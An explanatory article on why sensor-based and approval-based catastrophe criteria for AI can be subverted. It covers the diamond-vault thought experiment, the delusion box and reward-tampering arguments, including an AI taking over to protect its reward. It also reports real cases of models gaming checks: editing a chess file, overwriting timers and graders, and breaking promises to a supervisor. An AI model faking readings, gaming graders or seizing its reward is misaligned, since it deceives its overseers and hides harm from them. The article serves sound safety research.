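# Catastrophe criteria based on sensors or human approval, and how they are subverted

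## What does it mean to define catastrophe by sensors or by approval?

A safety specification for an AI system defines which effects of the system's actions are acceptable. It needs a catastrophe criterion, which is a rule that sorts outcomes into catastrophic and acceptable. The people who write this rule seldom observe outcomes directly, so they often count an outcome as safe when the sensor readings are normal, or when a reviewer who has looked at the readings approves. A capable AI system can cause a catastrophe and still meet the criterion by corrupting the readings or misleading the reviewer. AI safety researchers have worked on this loophole for about a decade.

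### A diamond, a camera and a planner

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a high-security building that protects one diamond. The building is full of sensors and actuators, and the right combination of them can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them.

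The AI chooses its actions by search. A predictor takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. Many candidate sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the forecast video and say whether it looks good. The designers collect many such judgements, train a model to imitate them, and have the AI carry out a sequence whose forecast video scores well.

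In this arrangement, the video is the only evidence about the diamond. A plan might put a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, and the footage could look just as good as if nobody had touched the diamond.

### The world, the record and the verdict

A criterion for the vault could be a rule about the state of the world: the real diamond is still in the building. It could be a rule about the recorded measurements, which makes it a sensor-based criterion: the last frame of the video shows a diamond on the pedestal. Or it could accept whatever an overseer approves after seeing those measurements, which makes it an approval-based criterion. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system. On an ordinary day the three rules agree. A few less ordinary days pull them apart:

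| What happens | The world | Rule about the last frame | Overseer who watches the whole video |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | catastrophic | rejects | rejects |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy in full view | catastrophic | accepts | rejects |
| A thief makes the same swap while the camera replays old footage | catastrophic | accepts | approves |
| The diamond is safe, but a cable fails and the screen goes black | acceptable | rejects | rejects |

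The overseer does better than the crude rule in the second case because a person has background knowledge that nobody wrote into the rule. In the third case, the overseer has nothing to apply that knowledge to.

Let *w* be an outcome, meaning everything that happens in and around the vault, whether or not anyone sees it. Let *o(w)* be the record of that outcome, here the video and any other stored readings, and let *C* be the set of outcomes that are actually catastrophic. A sensor-based criterion applies a fixed test to *o(w)*, while an approval-based criterion uses the verdict of an overseer who is shown *o(w)*. A false pass is an outcome in *C* that the criterion accepts.

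If two outcomes produce the same record, *o(w₁) = o(w₂)*, any criterion that depends only on the record must treat them alike, even when *w₁* is in *C* and *w₂* is not. Accepting both gives a false pass on *w₁*, and rejecting both gives a false alarm on *w₂*. A more intelligent or patient overseer would face the same problem, because those qualities affect only what the overseer concludes from the record.

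Laws commonly use criteria based on what happens in the world. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds don't refer to what a monitor displayed. Theorists have tried to define catastrophe the same way in mathematics. Most recently, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) bases its definition on the states an environment passes through.

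Formal work does not always distinguish *w* from *o(w)*, though. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives the example of a coding agent that maintains software for a business, where the "outcome" is a sequence of future observations: prompts, incoming data, and logs from tests and use. In the version for a power company, the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. If the logs are the only information about outages in those observations, then a grid with no outages and a grid whose outages go unlogged count as the same outcome.

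### Two early definitions by approval

The idea of letting a judge define catastrophe predates the vault example. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), a blog post republished in 2019, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not tolerate it even once. Its example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning gives good results on average, which is not enough when even one failure is unacceptable.

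In his model, an agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle, which might be a quality-assurance analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. It can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. After deployment, the agent can no longer consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

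Christiano would mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that people have a right to expect it to handle. With unlimited queries to the oracle, the trainer could in principle search every possible environment before each episode for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds none. This search takes exponential time, so Christiano proposed replacing it with an adversary that learns to set up situations in which the agent fails.

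All of this depends on the oracle. Christiano said a human could serve as the oracle only for weak systems, because a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. He wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems that was more competent than the system in training and had some adequate way of understanding what that system was doing.

In a comment on the republished post, Rohin Shah questioned a different assumption of Christiano's, that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. If the oracle judges by observations alone and the environment can do anything computable, then for every observation the oracle would mark as catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter how the agent acts. No policy is then safe, so the problem has no solution. Shah thought this could be avoided either by limiting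 what the environment can do or by having the oracle judge the agent's actions as well.

Another commenter, rmoehn, answered that the post already gives the oracle both observations and actions, and that the two conditions cover the rest. Shah had seen this but thought the post omitted a requirement that the oracle be able to decide whether the agent could have known better, and rmoehn eventually agreed. Such an oracle catches foreseeable catastrophes, which is a weaker guarantee than the post seemed to offer. Shah's argument concerns bad observations that no agent could have prevented, but the same reasoning applies to reassuring observations. In the vault example, an environment that can produce any observation can produce reassuring ones while the diamond is stolen.

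A year after Christiano's post, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built a working system that used human approval to define catastrophe, described in *Trial without Error*. They wanted a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from a score by trial and error, to master a task without causing a single catastrophe. They deliberately avoided a formal definition and counted an action as catastrophic if the human overseer deemed it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

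A human overseer watched the agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The program stored each situation and proposed action with a label for whether the overseer had blocked it. The team trained a classifier, the Blocker, on these labels to imitate the overseer, and it then took over the overseer's role. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team defined some: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

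Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With it, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. The second half of *Trial without Error* describes less success in Road Runner. An agent that dies at the right moment in that game repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get, so dying can raise its score. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker didn't stop it, presumably because that position was unlike its training examples. Correcting labels for twenty minutes and then retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame.

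These false passes were mild because everything that mattered was on the screen, and a human who looked at the agent in the corner would have known what was about to happen. The human's judgment was sound but had been copied imperfectly, whereas in the vault example the judgment itself is wrong.

### The case for these criteria

One good reason to define catastrophe this way, despite the loophole, is that people can check whether the criterion has been met. Two reviewers can watch the same video and compare notes, and an auditor can read a meter. Regulators care about this. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits its signatories to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to release a model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the criteria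 must be measurable and fixed in advance, so that a company cannot shift its tolerance when a launch is near. A criterion based on facts nobody can observe would not prevent that.

Judgements also serve as training data, and collecting enough of them takes little human time unless catastrophes are rare. *Trial without Error* estimates this time by multiplying the seconds per label, the number of observations for each catastrophe seen, and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes, so that the overseer saw 100,000 observations for each one, the same calculation gives 110 days.

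Probably the strongest argument for human approval is that an overseer can apply a concept that nobody knows how to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) strongly favors formal specifications but acknowledges how hard they are to write. For example, whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed model of that world. "Harm" is also vague at the edges. The rule could forbid only advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but then somebody has to extract beliefs from a black box. A human judge can decide case by case without solving these problems. The paper rates kinds of specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. A pool of human judges is at level 1, and a natural-language rule interpreted by a black-box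 AI is at level 2. Level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want, which nobody has, while human judges can already be hired.

Finally, someone who judges results does not need to know how to produce them. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The vault's owner could likewise reward an AI for stopping burglars without knowing how to stop them. This is much of the appeal of very capable AI, so we would lose a great deal by banning judgment by results.

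### What a criterion does in practice

Developers use a catastrophe criterion at different points in a system's life. As a training signal, it lowers the reward for whatever it rejects. As a filter, it blocks rejected plans before they are carried out. As a test before deployment, it determines whether the system is used at all.

Filtering actions and penalizing catastrophes can give quite different results from the same verdicts. Saunders and colleagues compared their filtering scheme with an agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but was never blocked. That agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them altogether. In Pong, this was because it lost its aversion as it went on learning and had to cause another catastrophe to get it back. A filter keeps working even when the agent forgets. The filter's job is harder in the vault, because it must act before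 anything has happened. It has to judge the predictor's forecast of *o(w)*, which is one step further from *w* than *o(w)* itself.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that humans cannot approve every action when AI agents carry out long, complex sequences of actions. It recommends matching approval checkpoints to the risk and reversibility of the action, reviewing actions in batches, and using AI to assist oversight. It would also let developers relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

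*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of human verdict in all three roles. The project worked with a language model that continues short stories, and counted a continuation as catastrophic if it newly injured a character. Contractors labelled story excerpts as injurious, non-injurious or unsure, and the team treated "unsure" as injurious in training. The team trained a classifier on these labels and used it to filter the story model's output. With a very strict threshold, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious excerpts in the test set, but rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones.

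For a harder test, the team paid contractors to search for injurious text that the classifier would let through. Using a software tool, they needed 13 minutes per example against the original classifier and 26 against the final one. Other contractors confirmed that each example was injurious. Ziegler and colleagues state that their approach assumes some oversight process can safely detect catastrophes in arbitrary new examples during training. This is close to true for one-sentence story continuations, which is partly why they chose the task. Where it is false, an outcome that misleads the labellers earns reward in training, gets through the filter and counts as a success in the test.

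## Why does searching for good plans find the loophole?

A rule that uses only the footage can't distinguish a real success from a fake when their footage is identical, and randomizing its decisions doesn't help. If the rule accepts this footage with probability *p*, it accepts the fake with probability *p* and rejects the real success with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. If the recordings differ slightly, but no test accepts the real footage more than 5 percentage points more often than the fake, the error rates still add up to at least 95%.

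In many settings this limit causes little trouble. A broken thermometer can show a normal temperature, yet people rely on thermometers because they rarely fail that way and nobody is trying to make them do so. The limit matters more for an AI that searches through plans, because it examines many candidates and keeps whichever scores best.

### Two invented examples

Suppose the vault's AI has only two plans to choose from (the numbers here are made up). Guarding the diamond gives reassuring footage 90% of the time, since a burglar sometimes gets through. Replacing the camera feed gives reassuring footage 99% of the time, because it doesn't depend on stopping burglars. It also does nothing to protect the diamond. A planner that maximizes the chance of reassuring footage will replace the feed, even if better guarding raises the 90% to 98%.

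In the second invented example, one plan in 10,000 is an undetectable fake and the planner draws plans at random. The chance that *n* draws include at least one fake is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 plans, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. Real planners refine promising candidates instead of drawing at random, so they may reach a rare high-scoring plan much sooner.

A planner that finds a fake won't necessarily choose it, because some honest plans may also get the top score. Suppose one plan in 100 gets the top score by really keeping the diamond safe, and one in 10,000 gets it by faking. A planner that picks at random among the top scorers then picks a fake about 1% of the time. On a harder job, where only one plan in a million really works and fakes are as common as before, it picks a fake about 99% of the time. So the loophole matters most on tasks where good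 solutions are rare, which are often the tasks people most want a capable AI to do.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) shows some sign of this in practice. It gives AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. In 57.1% of verdicts, judges classed the agent's final solution as reward hacking, meaning that it scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The rate fell as the datasets grew, apparently because an honest solution became easier to find.

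None of this requires an intention to deceive. A program that did nothing except sort plans by score would make the same choice.

### Planners, trained policies and thieves

A planner compares plans when it acts, so even on its first day of use it can choose a plan that fakes the footage in a way nobody has seen before. It only needs a predictor good enough to forecast the footage that plan would produce. A more accurate predictor therefore lets the planner find more fakes, along with more genuine plans.

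A trained policy is a network that maps situations to actions, without necessarily comparing forecasts. The pressure toward loopholes comes from training, which strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high score. In the simplest case, the policy has to try a fake, or something close to one, by chance before training can strengthen it. The Road Runner agent that waited in the corner for the Coyote had millions of frames in which to find that behavior.

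A thief who wants the diamond has a reason to fool the sensors whatever the AI's designers do, but the AI can still make things worse. A plan that stops the thief may get the same score as one that lets a careful thief loop the footage, and then the planner has no reason to prefer the plan that protects the diamond. If stopping the thief risks a struggle in front of the camera, leaving the thief alone scores higher.

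### Rewards, constraints and patches

When reassuring footage is the reward, almost any plan can score higher by making the footage look better, so there is constant pressure to fake it. A criterion used as a constraint only rules out some of the system's plans for another goal, so it creates this pressure only when it blocks a plan the system would otherwise choose.

Suppose an AI has to reduce the vault's electricity bill, and a filter rejects any plan whose forecast video shows an empty pedestal. Dimming the corridor lights saves money and passes because nothing is stolen. Switching off the locks saves more, but it lets a thief in, and the filter rejects the plan because the video shows the empty pedestal. If the AI switches off the locks and also freezes the camera image, it gets the same saving and the plan passes. With the filter in place, a search for the largest saving therefore leads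 to a theft that the camera doesn't show.

The Atari experiments fit this pattern. The Blocker worked in Pong, where it hardly limited the agent's score, but not in Road Runner, where the agent could score extra points by getting past it.

Patching the loophole behind each fake that reviewers find makes fakes rarer, but it leaves the ones reviewers can't recognize. Suppose that the fakes in the second example are of 100 equally common kinds and that reviewers can recognize 90 of them. After 90 patches, the reviewers find no more fakes, and the record looks the same as it would if none were left, even though 10 kinds remain. The chance that a search of 10,000 plans includes a fake falls from 63% to about 10%, but for a search of 100,000 plans it is 63% again.

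Simplifying the score is not a dependable remedy either. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in for the true objective unhackable if raising the stand-in's expected value can never lower the true objective's. They show that leaving out some terms, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually doesn't produce an unhackable stand-in.

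### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) works out what ideal agents would do if they could edit their own observations. The agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No real computer could run AIXI, but it gives an idea of what very good planning would do.

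In their model, every observation passes from the environment to the agent through a "delusion box". The box applies a function *d* that turns one observation into another. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes the program for *d*. At the start, *d* leaves observations unchanged. In the vault, *d* would be whatever happens between the camera lens and the recording.

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than *P*. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn full reward if there were no box. The agent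 will therefore use the box if *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). For example, if *r̄* is 1/2, being more than two-thirds sure that the box exists is enough.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is closer to the vault's planner. Its goal is to pass a test applied to its observations, and the value of passing halves with every step of delay. The agent fakes the observations if that is quicker than producing them honestly. If honest success takes ten steps and faking takes three, the agent will try to fake them whenever it puts the chance that the delusion box exists above 1 in 128.

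An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent has little use for it, because output that the agent programmed itself can't teach it anything about the environment. Ring and Orseau give arguments for these results, not proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes to avoid the problem by defining utility on the agent's model of the environment, so that model has to be accurate.

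Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learning agent with the box can give itself full reward for as long as its code survives. In the simplified case they analyze, the optimal such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

In the delusion box model, the reward is just a number in the agent's input. People mean something by the rewards they send, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that even a clever agent can never be certain what. If people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

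Michael Cohen explained the argument and its assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, which sets aside the problem of measuring how good the world is. A camera films the number, software reads it, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent can explain its rewards with a distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every reward the agent has received.

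This is the problem of identical footage again, but here the agent can run an experiment by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent abandons the distal model. No experiment could favor the distal model, because the agent only ever receives what came through the camera. Its best plan is now to keep a high number in front of the camera indefinitely and make sure nobody interferes. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world, since people would switch the agent off if it tried anything less.

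The argument rests on six assumptions, and the interview brings out where several of them could fail:

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human | Narrow tasks that a system can do without working out its goal as it goes along |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Agents designed otherwise; Cohen has designed one |
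| The proximal model is not far less plausible than the distal one at the outset | Chess, where "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a story about a computer on Earth |
| Experiments are cheap | Myopic agents, which care only about the next few rewards |
| The agent's possible actions include a way to take control of its reward, and it can find one | Agents with very few possible actions |
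| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent if winning is possible | Cohen considers this fairly clear |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about plausibility. Cohen defends it by saying that an agent whose job requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras needs little extra to represent the proximal model. One of the hosts suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps through a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button", which still fits everything the agent has observed. But he thought enough such exceptions might make the model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he wanted people to investigate this.

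### Do trained systems pursue the signal itself?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) asks whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known argument that they probably won't. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward, and he doubts that training usually produces one.

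Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, which are about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again and would put away less trash, so a robot that cares about putting away trash leaves the button alone. Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the goal. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans did not end up pursuing it as their goal.

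Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but considers AIXI a poor guide to trained systems. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat actions that earned reward but don't plan through a model of the world. His objection therefore doesn't apply to the vault's planner, which searches for good-looking video because its designers programmed it to, not because it learned to in training.

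The objection is stronger against the claim that trained policies will pursue reward, and most replies to the essay are about trained policies. Paul Christiano, who helped write the vault example, wrote that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favor it. Steven Byrnes thought an agent might become attached to completing the task early on, while doing so still led to reward, and might then avoid experiences that would change this. Lukas Finnveden found that plausible if completing the task stops being the best way to get reward only when the AI can seize control of its reward. But he argued that an AI that learns from human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. His point counts heavily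 against approval-based criteria, because human ratings are constantly wrong in small ways. Byrnes answered that other features of training could outweigh a small advantage in reward.

Others rejected more of Turner's argument. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the interview, Cohen doubted that an agent could get far more reward than any human without trying to. He also pointed out that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must learn its goal from something it observes, such as the score, and can interfere with that source.

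By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that nearly all of it was specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and not an attempt to raise the reward number for its own sake. He cited an Anthropic experiment that tried to nudge Claude into modifying its own reward function, in which Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he gave up one of his original arguments, which assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models have already learned the concept, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it.

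A commenter on that post described a model that was supposed to minimize a function's running time but overwrote the timer to return zero. Another commenter thought the timer should count as an input to the reward function, like a camera. If so, looping the vault's footage is specification gaming too. A system can defeat a sensor-based criterion without having reward as a goal, so the vault would be no safer even if Turner is right about reward.

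A model that tracks what its judge wants is a greater threat to an approval-based criterion. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the judge and the developers want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which the two disagree, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy might learn that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, favors single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. The difference in how the copies then write code shows whose preferences the model follows.

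The researchers tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, while their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on other models. In one coding-style test, it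 raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, though only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

These results are evidence against the view that trained models learn only the task. At least in this run, more reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted, as Christiano and Finnveden would have expected. The results don't show that the model values approval for its own sake, because the method can't distinguish this from pleasing the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Either motive gives a model a reason to produce a fake that the overseer will approve. But a model with a further purpose would lose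 its reason to please the overseer once the overseer could no longer affect it.

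## How can the sensors look fine while the catastrophe happens?

Information about a theft must pass through several steps before it affects the verdict. Something happens to the diamond (the event), which changes what is in front of the camera (the scene). The camera (the sensor) turns light from the scene into a signal, and a cable (the data channel) carries the signal to a recorder, which saves it as a file (the stored record). Suppose a program then calculates the percentage of each day's frames that show a diamond (the summary score), and the catastrophe criterion accepts any day that scores at least 99.9%. A failure at any of these steps can produce an acceptable score on the day the diamond disappears.

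| Link | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Event to scene | A thief hangs a photograph of the pedestal in front of the lens |
| Scene to sensor | The camera's light detector jams and keeps repeating its last reading |
| Sensor to data channel | A device on the cable replaces the signal with old footage |
| Data channel to stored record | Someone overwrites tonight's file with last night's |
| Stored record to summary score | The program mistakes a glass paperweight for a diamond |
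| Summary score to verdict | A theft in the last minute of the day leaves the score at 99.93%, above the threshold |

Some of these failures require action by a thief, while others are ordinary faults. If each of the six links had an independent 1% chance of an ordinary fault, at least one would fail about 6% of the time, and strengthening any link would lower that rate. But if a planner is searching for high scores, strengthening five links may achieve nothing, because the planner can exploit the sixth.

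Where a check takes place in the chain also affects what it can detect. If the camera digitally signs each frame together with the time it was taken, an auditor can tell whether anyone has replaced the signal in the cable or overwritten the file, even with the camera's own old footage. But if someone puts a photograph in front of the lens, the camera will sign its picture of the photograph too, and that signature will be valid.

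### Corrupted readings, staged scenes and blind spots

When someone jams the camera or overwrites the file, the record no longer matches the scene. The owner can protect the equipment, for example with signed footage, locked cabinets and regular tests in which a technician holds a known object up to the camera.

None of this helps against the photograph, since the equipment records it correctly. To uncover a staged scene, somebody has to test the object for a property that the fake lacks. For instance, diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so a thermal probe can expose a glass copy that looks perfect on video.

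Sometimes the sensors are accurate but don't cover the harm. Suppose the AI stops a robbery by flooding the corridor with fire-suppression gas, which suffocates a guard. The footage correctly shows the real diamond on its pedestal, and the thermal probe confirms it. No sensor covers the corridor, and the criterion doesn't mention guards. To remove this blind spot, the designers would have to foresee this kind of harm and measure it. A detector for measurement tampering wouldn't help, because the AI hasn't tampered with any measurement. Blind spots may well be the easiest way for a catastrophe to pass the criterion, since the plan needs no extra steps to produce convincing footage.

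### Why do the humans look safe?

Christiano and colleagues also consider a much larger version of the vault, in which a powerful AI looks after human beings and cameras show them living the kind of lives they want. The obvious explanation for the footage is that the AI has met people's needs and the sensors have gone on working as usual. But other causes could produce the same footage:

- The data may not come from the camera at all.
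- The camera's photodetectors may have failed.
- The camera may work but point at a moving picture of a person.
- It may be filming automata built to look like people.
- The people may be real, but actors trained to look happy.
- The original people may still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

The list is ordered from the data channel back to the event. In the last case, the right people are in the right place and the camera films them accurately, so no inspection of the equipment would reveal the problem.

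Christiano and colleagues therefore focus on *why* things look normal. Their examples include a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one between 7:05 and 7:06. People can argue about what counts as "the same chair", but it plainly looks the same because someone chose a good match, not because nothing has happened to it. Likewise, if a man says that the capital of France is Paris, we assume he is remembering it, but a machine that had replaced part of his brain could make him say the same word for a very different reason. The overseers would need to know that the usual explanation was false, but they wouldn't need a full account of the machine, which might use technology that no human understands.

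Christiano and colleagues also observe that these abnormal causes produce normal-looking footage only if someone does extra work. A moving picture in front of the lens could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their day, someone must have arranged that. This argument is convincing for footage of busy human lives, which few possible images resemble, but less so for simple or static records. An empty vault looks the same from one minute to the next, so a recorder that froze by accident would keep showing a safe vault. An indicator light with only two states can show the reassuring one by accident even more easily.

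### The valve at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, so the staff didn't know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes.

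The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The Commission also reported that the plant had added this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The plant's managers therefore knew the valve could stick open when they installed a light that couldn't detect it.

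Nobody had tampered with the light, and it worked as designed. But it didn't measure the valve's actual position, which a sensor on the valve itself would have done. Other things went wrong too, including poor training and misleading readings from other instruments. But if the operators had realized that the valve was open, they could have closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. They relied on the light to judge whether the reactor was losing coolant, so it was part of an informal sensor-based catastrophe criterion.

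### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over about 482,000 diesel cars. Software in these cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

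The testing laboratories' instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but Volkswagen had designed its cars to pollute less during tests than on ordinary roads, where the laboratories took no measurements. More accurate laboratory instruments would have made no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy because they drove cars fitted with portable instruments. The emissions limit regulated a routine harm rather than a catastrophe, but like a catastrophe criterion, it sorted results into acceptable and unacceptable.

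The light at Three Mile Island would have been wrong about the stuck valve whether or not anyone was looking at it, but the Volkswagens behaved differently because they were being tested. One way to look for gaming is therefore to change the measurement conditions without warning and see whether the behavior changes. Gaming can also undo a repair to the measurement, since a manufacturer that wants to pass can study the new test and rewrite its software, while a stuck valve does not adapt to a new position sensor.

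A planner that searches for good readings resembles Volkswagen in this respect. It can also exploit a gap that nobody created on purpose. If an AI ran the reactor and were scored on the valve light, it could score well just by sending the signal to close the valve, and it would gain nothing by checking whether the valve had closed.

### Timers, graders and chess pieces

AI agents already interfere with the records and programs that score them. Most documented cases involve only a task score, so a successful fake makes the model look more capable than it is but doesn't conceal a catastrophe.

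TIME reported in February 2025 that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had set seven models to play chess against a much stronger program. In a losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, and its opponent resigned. Some older models tried such tricks only when the researchers prompted them, but o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did so on their own.

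METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behavior in OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, which the scoring system timed and checked against a known correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 changed how the scoring program tested whether two answers were equal, so that any answer would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the program that judged its work with one that always gave full marks.

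How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. One possible reason is that the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea. These figures may be too low, because when METR compared its two ways of finding cheating on an earlier model's runs, each missed cases the other caught.

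The model could often recognize that this was not what users wanted. After it had planned the trick with the timer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions also did little to stop the behavior. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for one task. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so small differences between these rates mean little. Human testers could earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

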